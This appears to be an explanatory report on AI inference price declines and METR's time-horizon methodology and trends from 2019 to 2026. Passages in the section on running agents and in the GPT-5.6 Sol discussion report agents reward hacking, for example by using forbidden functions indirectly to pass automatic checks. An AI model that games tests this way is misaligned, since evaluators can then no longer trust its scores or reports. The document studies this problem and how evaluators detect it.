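| Benchmark | Fall per year, frontier models | 90% interval | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the price decline as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The SWE-bench figure adds little support because its interval extends below 1, so the price may not have fallen and may even have risen.

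They attribute the slower fall among all models to many developers caring more about speed, or about skills that these benchmarks don't test. Some of the difference probably comes from the selection, because a new model stays in the frontier sample only if it improves on earlier ones. The frontier rate suits a customer who shops around for the cheapest model that can do a particular job, but it is too optimistic for someone who stays with one supplier.

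The team also split the GPQA Diamond results into score bands and fitted a trend to each. Prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band and 1.7 per year in the lowest. The team could not find a good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, where prices dropped suddenly. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, showed no such drop, so the team suspects that competition among closed models caused the drop.

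### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also use open-weight models to separate technical progress from changes in profit margins. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. On the frontier, the price of open-weight models for a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. To remove the contribution of better chips, the team assumed that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing by 1.43 leaves 3.2 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on AIME, so they estimate that better algorithms cut inference costs about threefold a year.

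They estimate the effect of competition by dividing the rate of price decline for closed models by the rate for open ones. Using the rate for all models as a stand-in for closed ones gives a factor of about 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. In logarithmic terms, algorithms then account for about 70% of the price decline on GPQA Diamond but just under half on AIME, where competition explains more than a third.

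The threefold figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval on GPQA Diamond of 1.5 to 6.8. Including every open-weight model, instead of just those on the frontier, reduces the estimated price decline on GPQA Diamond to a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than better hardware alone should have produced. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, distillation from stronger models, and designs that use only part of the network for each token.

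Gundlach and colleagues cite as support an experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with the hardware held constant. But that is only about 1.8-fold a year, which is closer to the decline in the lowest score band than to the threefold estimate. The 2.8-fold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency is closer to that estimate, but it concerns training, not inference.

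Price records may also be distorted because AI companies may be selling below cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter, objected that investors have let these companies run large losses, so falling prices partly reflect subsidies. Subsidies affect the price level more than the rate of decline. If companies had always absorbed half the cost, every price would be half as high, but prices would have fallen at the same rate. Only a growing subsidy would exaggerate the rate, and to produce a tenfold fall in one year by itself, it would have to grow from nothing to 90% of the cost. Using the open-weight trend also reduces this problem somewhat, because a company that only rents out computing power has less reason to sell at a loss for long.

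### Cost per correct answer and cost per coding task

A model with a low price per attempt can still be expensive to use if it usually fails. Cost-of-pass, a measure that Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025, accounts for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds a fifth of the time, a correct answer costs five cents on average. This assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer, which is easier in mathematics than in most work. Gundlach and colleagues report that cost-of-pass fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but by a factor of only 3.23 a year on the harder problems of the 2024 AIME competition. The measure was the same in both cases, so the choice of problems alone changed the result by a factor of more than seven.

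Prices appear to have fallen faster on two coding benchmarks than *The Price of Progress* reports. On WeirdML, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is about a 64-fold drop per year. GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents per task in June 2023, and a later open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, matched it for 0.14 cents. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the cost fell at a broadly similar rate over a shorter period.

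The two-month figure depends a good deal on how the line is fitted. An ordinary regression, which treats all the scatter as error in the costs, gives a halving time of 2.4 months on WeirdML. Treating it all as error in the dates gives 1.7 months. Over a year, costs fall by a factor of about 33 at the first rate and nearly 150 at the second. For Aider, the same choice moves the halving time from 2.4 months to 1.0, which makes its yearly rate almost useless. The WeirdML series also applies 2025 prices to models from earlier years. This makes little difference for closed models, whose prices rarely change after release, but some open models may have cost more when they were new.

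### Prices in 2026

In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling overall by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) followed in September with a more careful Epoch study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They calculated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. It fell faster for mathematics (a factor of 16 to 19 a year) than for games (7 to 10). The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), measures the decline from 2023. Rougher evidence going back to GPT-3's commercial release in November 2021 suggests a similar rate.

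Their best-known example is well above that average. A reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell by a factor of 725, or about 80 per year.

Others have made similar estimates from Artificial Analysis's own cost-per-task figures. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, puts the cost of a given level of performance at about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier and describes the decline as accelerating. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gives a fall of 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months. That range is too wide to test anything, because it runs from less than fivefold a year (tenfold in eighteen months) to 10,000-fold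 a year (a hundredfold in six months).

Posted prices were still falling in the summer of 2026, sometimes without a new model. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on 30 July, to $0.20 per million input tokens. This appears in a price series as a fivefold gain, although the model had the same name and a price cut alone is not evidence of a technical advance. The 31 July version of a rival model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. The programmer Willison (2026) thought it might be the best value available, based on Artificial Analysis's chart of capability against cost per task.

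The effective prices businesses paid also fell. Fortune (2026) reported in September, citing data from the payments company Ramp, that they had dropped 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic since 1 August. Anthropic still charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI. These figures do not hold performance fixed, so some of the drop could come from customers choosing smaller models.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a rapid decline. It builds a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Economists usually track the price of the same product over time. By that method, AI prices fell only about 10% a year in 2025 and 2026, because companies tend to cut prices by releasing new models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of about 2.1. But the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models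 increased token use faster than the price per token fell.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Record | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens, cheapest non-reasoning models | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| WeirdML, 2023–2025 | Whole tasks, cheapest models | about 64× |
| Roodman and Bye | Whole questions, cheapest models | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark runs, frontier models | 5× to 10× |
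| Zhu | Tokens, posted prices across the market | 2.1× |
| Zhu | Completed tasks | about 1× |

Most of the difference between Zhu's results and the others probably comes from which models they count. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can do the job. An index of the whole market also includes many models that are more expensive for the same performance, which makes the average price decline slower. *The Price of Progress* shows the same effect on a smaller scale when it adds models from behind the frontier. The results are therefore compatible, since the lowest price can fall very quickly while the typical price falls slowly.

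Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a slower decline than the 2025 study by Epoch AI. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and they start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. The first two are convincing. Each trend in the 2025 study had only four to nine prices, so one very cheap model could change the slope a great deal. The third is harder to accept, because Epoch AI's own data showed faster declines after January 2024 than before.

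Training aimed at the benchmarks can inflate every one of these rates. If a small model has seen the test questions, or its developer has tuned it for similar ones, it can reach the target score at a low price without being as useful as the older model it replaces. Epoch AI acknowledges that small distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Zhu tested the effect of contamination by leaving out benchmarks that showed signs of it. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, equal to two thirds of the measured decline. A price index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order, so a stable ranking doesn't show that a price trend is reliable.

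### Which levels are still getting cheaper

As of September 2026, the price of newly reached abilities showed no sign of falling more slowly than before. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. The same pattern may explain the gap between the rates of 31-fold and 1.7-fold a year in *The Price of Progress*, since models generally reached the highest scores last.

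So a slowdown at an old level of performance does not mean that progress in general has slowed, but it is a reason not to extend the first year's rate for long. In one essay, Epoch AI considers a program that an AI can first write for $50,000 and suggests that, if the fastest declines continue, it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. The essay also says the decline could slow because a model below some size is probably too small to be a capable agent, however well its developers train it.

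Although the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of o3 on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The range of 3 to 18 is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders in the period.

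Higher spending also accounts for part of the apparent progress. On GPQA Diamond, the scores of models on the price-performance frontier rose by 1.30 logit units a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of running the test held constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks, where record scores improved only 12% and 14% faster than scores at constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues think this may be because reinforcement learning raised those scores without directly making the models more expensive to run.

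Most of these records track the price of answering short questions whose answers a computer can check. SWE-bench Verified is the closest to a programmer's ordinary work, but its evidence is the weakest, with 13 prices on the frontier and an interval for the yearly price change that runs from an increase to a 32-fold fall. A customer who wants to estimate how soon today's agents will be cheap therefore has to rely on rates from science quizzes and competition mathematics, where small models have done unusually well.

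## How timed-task tests produce a time horizon

Science quizzes and mathematics contests consist of short, separate questions, so they are weak evidence of how well agents handle work that takes a person a day. METR tests such work directly by giving the same software tasks to skilled people and AI agents. Kwa and colleagues described the procedure in 2025, and METR has since kept its main steps but changed many of the tasks.

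### The tasks

The first task set, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. The other 66 tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these short tasks to measure the early models in a trend that begins in 2019, because GPT-3 could not solve anything in HCAST.

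In one three-second task, the agent picks the shell script (a file of commands) from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. In a 56-minute task, it works out from examples how to convert data files from one format to another, then writes a Python program to do it. One eight-hour task starts with a program that tests trades on past market data. The agent must make it run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip, and everything the program did before must still work.

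A computer program scores every task in TH1. Some tasks allow only success or failure. Others produce a score on a scale, and METR sets the threshold for success. For an HCAST task, the threshold is the score that the human testers were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

For TH1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily cheat. These changes brought the total to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's researchers judged some of the results themselves, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue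 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The human times

METR's human testers, called baseliners, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, without AI tools, and METR recorded their screens and audio. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds or more to each attempt. TH1 drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

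The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful human times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. Human times usually include a few very slow attempts, which raise an ordinary average much more than a geometric mean. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts agents' success better. Every RE-Bench task instead counts as eight hours long, because its testers had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could.

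Leaving out failed attempts is a more questionable choice, because only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues reasonably argue that many testers failed for reasons that don't apply to a machine, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of expertise in the subject. The bonuses also gave testers a reason to abandon a hard task early for one more likely to pay. But leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes in three hours and two others give up after eight, METR records a three-hour task. The bias is probably largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the testers succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

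Because of the failures, the same method gives people a horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though testers could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues, who calculated this figure, regard it as artificially low because of the payment scheme. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an agent with an eight-hour horizon is only as capable as a tester given eight hours.

Some tasks have no usable measurement of how long they take a person. For 21 HCAST tasks in TH1, researchers estimated the length from informal trial runs and from similar tasks with successful attempts. Estimates matter much more in TH1.1, where METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The best agents of 2026 have horizons in this range, so their figures depend heavily on researchers' estimates.

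A task's length also depends on how much the person already knows about the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code on a handful of real repairs. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. Contractors' times also include overhead. In a small sample of recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, the testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

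### Running the agents

To test a model, METR first turns it into an agent. Staff try the model on a small development set, separate from the test tasks, then choose a scaffold and fix technical faults. In 2025 most models ran in a basic scaffold that let them issue one Python or Bash command at a time and see the result. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan, propose three commands based on the plan and three without it, and score all six twice. It then runs the command with the best average score. GPT-2 could not read enough text at once to use any of these scaffolds, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task.

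By 2026 METR's options included Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The testing software can noticeably change a model's measured horizon. For TH1.1, METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing platform, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. Both models scored significantly better in Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them. But most of the change in horizons between TH1 and TH1.1 came from the new tasks and from random variation between runs.

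The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task (the 2025 study used about eight), within a limit on tokens and time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to complete the thousand or so runs, instead of the roughly one day they should take in theory, because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check the results.

Much of the checking is for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. For instance, one RE-Bench problem is to build a language model without using certain standard programming functions. Agents sometimes used the forbidden functions indirectly, in ways an automatic check could not catch. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks that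 the agent had enough tokens, because an agent that failed might have solved the task with more.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

At this point METR has a human time for each task and a record of the agent's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the two together:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

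Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Each agent gets its own *h* and *b*.

Suppose an agent has *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, start with the odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so *b* multiplied by the number of doublings below *h* must equal ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. Halving four hours 2.3 times gives about 48 minutes. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

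| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 71 seconds | 99% |
| 8 minutes | 95% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a change in results at some task lengths also changes the fit at others. An agent that improves only on very long tasks will have a flatter curve, and its calculated 80% horizon can fall even though it got no worse at any task.

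The method resembles item response theory, which designers of school and psychological tests use to estimate a person's ability and each question's difficulty together. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the human time. This lets METR express ability in hours and calculate each agent's horizon separately, so testing a new agent doesn't change the horizons of the old ones. The method assumes that difficulty for AI increases linearly with the logarithm of human time. Across all the models in the 2025 study, human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates, so the assumption is reasonable overall, though Nguyen and Fithian found that it fails for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

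METR's fit gives less weight to tasks that come in families, such as HCAST's crossword puzzles of different sizes, because an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Each task in a family of *n* tasks gets a weight of 1/√*n*. In a family of nine, each task counts for a third, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks instead of nine.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a resampling method called the bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the full set, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve to this sample and records the new horizon. After thousands of repetitions (10,000 in the 2025 study), the middle 95% of the horizons form the confidence interval. If a few hard tasks largely determine an agent's horizon, samples that omit them will give quite different horizons, and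 the interval will be wide. Adding tasks helps narrow it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate with TH1 and 2.3 times with TH1.1. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times, because METR treats those times as exact.

A horizon is also hard to measure if it is close to the length of the longest tasks in the set. To establish that an agent succeeds half the time at tasks of a certain length, METR needs plenty of tasks of about that length, including some that the agent fails. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best agents had nearly exhausted TH1.1 soon after its release. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

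### From horizons to a trend

METR plots each model's release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its horizon on the vertical axis. The release date is the day the developer first announced the model publicly. METR then fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. It uses only frontier models, so a small, cheap model released late does not lower the line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

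The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a sample with too many tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon. This moves the whole trend line up but changes its slope much less. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest available versions and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

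In 2025 METR compared the exponential trend with linear growth, in which horizons increase by the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth, in which they rise faster and faster and reach infinity on a particular date. Both alternatives fitted poorly, while the exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A rough check with three models shows why linear growth fails. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025. Linear growth between those two points would put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 73 minutes. Exponential growth would put it at about seven minutes, much closer to the five or so that METR measured.

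The hyperbola's poor fit is weaker evidence about the future than about the past. Kwa and colleagues argue that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially if anyone builds an AI that can do everything human experts can, because no task would be too long for it and its horizon would be infinite. They found no good sign of such a curve in their data by early 2025. They also considered a more flexible formula in which the growth rate changes, but expected it to fit the noise because they had only 12 frontier models. They could not estimate a ceiling for an S-curve because they had no evidence of a slowdown.

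### What a horizon does not mean

The chart has reached many people who don't know how METR makes it. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review judged that readers often misinterpreted the chart because its measures are complex. In January 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa that responds to some of the misreadings.

The horizon measures human working time, though it can be misread as the time an agent can run on its own. Agents are usually much faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. METR does not publish the agents' times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the details of the set-up.

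The GPT-5 agent always solved a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each task of that length. This limits how much retrying can help. If the agent succeeds half the time on the remaining third, one attempt at every task gives 50% success overall and two attempts give 58%. More attempts can't raise success above 67%, because the agent never solves the hardest third. Retrying also helps only if someone can tell which result is correct.

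A horizon also does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do. An eight-hour horizon would not allow an agent to replace everyone who works an eight-hour day. METR's tasks require little background knowledge, whereas an experienced employee relies on a great deal of it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

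A long task in METR's sense is something like repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Work that many people could share, such as the thousand mathematics problems or a search through ten million words of text, does not count as one long task. The agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should solve about 770 of a thousand one-hour problems, but its chance of completing a single thousand-hour task would be below 1% if its curve held for tasks that long.

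People who want to delegate work often ask for a 99% horizon, because an agent that fails half the time is useless for many purposes. METR does not report one because its tasks cannot support a reliable estimate. In the example, the 99% horizon is 71 seconds, about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR would need many more tasks that short, and it has trouble designing them and timing people on them reliably. With one attempt at each of 30 tasks of a given length, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail 0.3 tasks on average and one that succeeds 97% of the time would fail 0.9, too small a difference to tell them apart. Also, if a mistake in the instructions or scoring makes one task in 50 impossible, even a perfect agent cannot score above 98%, so it will appear to have no 99% horizon.

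METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. This is plausible, but an agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails twenty times as often as one that succeeds 99% of the time, and the remaining failures may have causes that take longer to fix.

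## Time horizons from 2019 to 2026 and how firm the figures are

METR found that GPT-2, released in February 2019, could do tasks that take a person two seconds. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably. Later analyses have mostly confirmed how fast horizons grew, but they also show that any single model's horizon is uncertain, often by a factor of two or more.

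### The horizons

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models, with 95% intervals in parentheses where METR published them.

| Model | Released | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not retested |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) |
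| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 121 min (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1.1 to 4.7 h) | 3 h 34 min (2 to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1.8 to 21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2.8 to 12 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not tested | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | not tested | over 16 h |

GPT-5's two horizons differ by more than an hour because they come from different sets of tasks. The change of tasks also affected comparisons between models. On TH1, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 minutes for the original. On TH1.1, the two versions were almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes.

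METR first estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the numbers in a fitted equation from becoming extreme. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected the estimate to about 12 hours. The difference is roughly a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the recent pace, and is small compared with the interval.

The record is also incomplete. In early September 2026, its newest entry was still Mythos Preview, added on 8 May, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon estimate. METR has limited staff time and publishes only estimates it has confidence in, so it advises readers not to treat the record as a complete list of the most capable models.

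### Doubling times

METR calculated the doubling time for three periods on each task set.

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.6× or 6.9× |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 10× or 17× |

METR usually rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The two figures for the whole period agree partly because they share data. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for TH1.1, so the longer TH1.1 trend includes their old horizons.

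The two task sets give different growth rates from 2023 onwards. The horizon of the original GPT-4 is 35% lower on TH1.1 than on the older set, and that of the later GPT-4 version is 57% lower, while GPT-5's is 55% higher and Opus 4.5's is 11% higher. These changes make the trend line steeper because they lower its early end and raise its late end. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, a natural result of updating the set without a strict selection rule. It considers the new set better overall.

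The choice of tasks therefore has a large effect on forecasts. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 21, and one of 131 days multiplies it by 48. METR notes that the TH1.1 rate lies within the interval for the TH1 rate. But that interval shows how much the rate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets share most of their tasks.

### Whether growth sped up in 2024

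METR raised the possibility of a speed-up in its first report. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post written after the release of TH1.1, gives the original estimate for the faster period as one doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt still saw a modest change, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) he put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by then through a large expansion of reinforcement learning, but they had not.

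The case that growth sped up became stronger with TH1.1. On TH1, the interval for models since 2023 overlaps heavily with the interval for the whole period, so the difference could easily be chance. On TH1.1, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the start of the TH1 interval for the whole period, at 162 days. The whole period includes the recent models, so the contrast with the years before 2023 must be larger than this comparison suggests. However, neither interval accounts for chance in which models companies released and METR tested, and METR gives no interval for the TH1.1 rate since 2024.

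Some accounts still quoted the older doubling time of seven months after the data no longer fit it. A news summary from April 2026, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, gives o3 a horizon of about two hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. Those models came out less than ten months apart, so their horizons imply a doubling every four months or less.

A speed-up need not have begun in any particular year. Joining a few points from the table gives a rough idea of the shape:

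| From | To | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 3.2 |

These figures use the TH1.1 horizons for every model except GPT-2. They would fit a single change around 2024 to a new, steady doubling time. They would also fit a trend that has been curving upwards all along, in which case the doubling time should keep shrinking. Given the interval for Opus 4.6 alone, the last doubling time could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.7 months. Even the slow end of that range is faster than either earlier period, so some speed-up is likely, but there are too few models to determine its shape. Jonas Moss makes the same criticism in the title of a February 2026 post, which Nguyen and Fithian cite among earlier critiques, saying that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories.

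Other measures add only a little evidence about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, which is independent support, but it comes mainly from subjects where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. WeirdML shows no speed-up, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

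### How the test ran out of hard tasks

By early 2026 the best agents could complete most of METR's test tasks. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, and even with the longer tasks added for TH1.1, the test soon stopped being hard enough.

On TH1, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 11.5 times the bottom. TH1.1 added more long tasks, which reduced this ratio to 4.3. But the ratio was 12.5 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of 131 days, horizons take about 16 months to grow by that factor, so an interval this wide cannot show whether one new model is ahead of the trend or behind it.

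A few dozen long tasks are too few to measure a time horizon precisely. Suppose an agent solves half of 31 unrelated tasks, each of which it either always solves or always fails. Its measured success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends roughly 18 points each way. With a slope of 0.6, the success curve falls by about 15 points per doubling of task length near its middle. An error of 18 points therefore moves the horizon by 1.2 doublings, or more than a factor of two in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because some of METR's tasks come in related families.

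The uncertainty is also greater above the estimate than below it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and its interval runs from 5.3 hours (a factor of 2.3 below) to 66 hours (a factor of 5.5 above). The upper end is so high because some bootstrap samples contain hardly any of the agent's few failures, and the fitted curve then extends far beyond the longest task.

Cotra, who works at METR, raised her forecast for 2026 without taking the 12-hour figure literally. Raising it was still reasonable, because even the bottom of the interval was slightly above the horizon she had started from in January. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

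The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, was near 11 hours, near 71 hours or above 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators scored runs in which the agent cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings.

Runs in which the agent cheated can be counted as failures, counted as successes or left out. Counting them as failures gives the lowest horizon, which is too low if the agent could have solved the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the highest horizon and credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving them out avoids both errors but removes the tasks on which the agent cheated, which may well be the hardest ones. The choice would matter less on an easier test, because the agent's honest failures would determine the position of the curve. The longest TH1.1 tasks take people about 30 hours, so the two higher figures are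 also extrapolations beyond any task the agent attempted. METR's record had no entry for Sol in early September.

### The update of November 2026

METR released a new task set, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Its longest tasks would take a person about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That rate is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, with an interval of about 5.5-fold to 52-fold.

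That interval excludes the original doubling time of about seven months. It includes both of TH1.1's estimates, which were 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. TH2 is therefore good evidence that growth remained fast through 2026, but not that it sped up again. The original plot of March 2025 had a doubling time of seven months, but Newsroom America gives it as four months, a figure that came later.

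The update also partly tests a forecast in *METR Time Horizons* that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing budgets. METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

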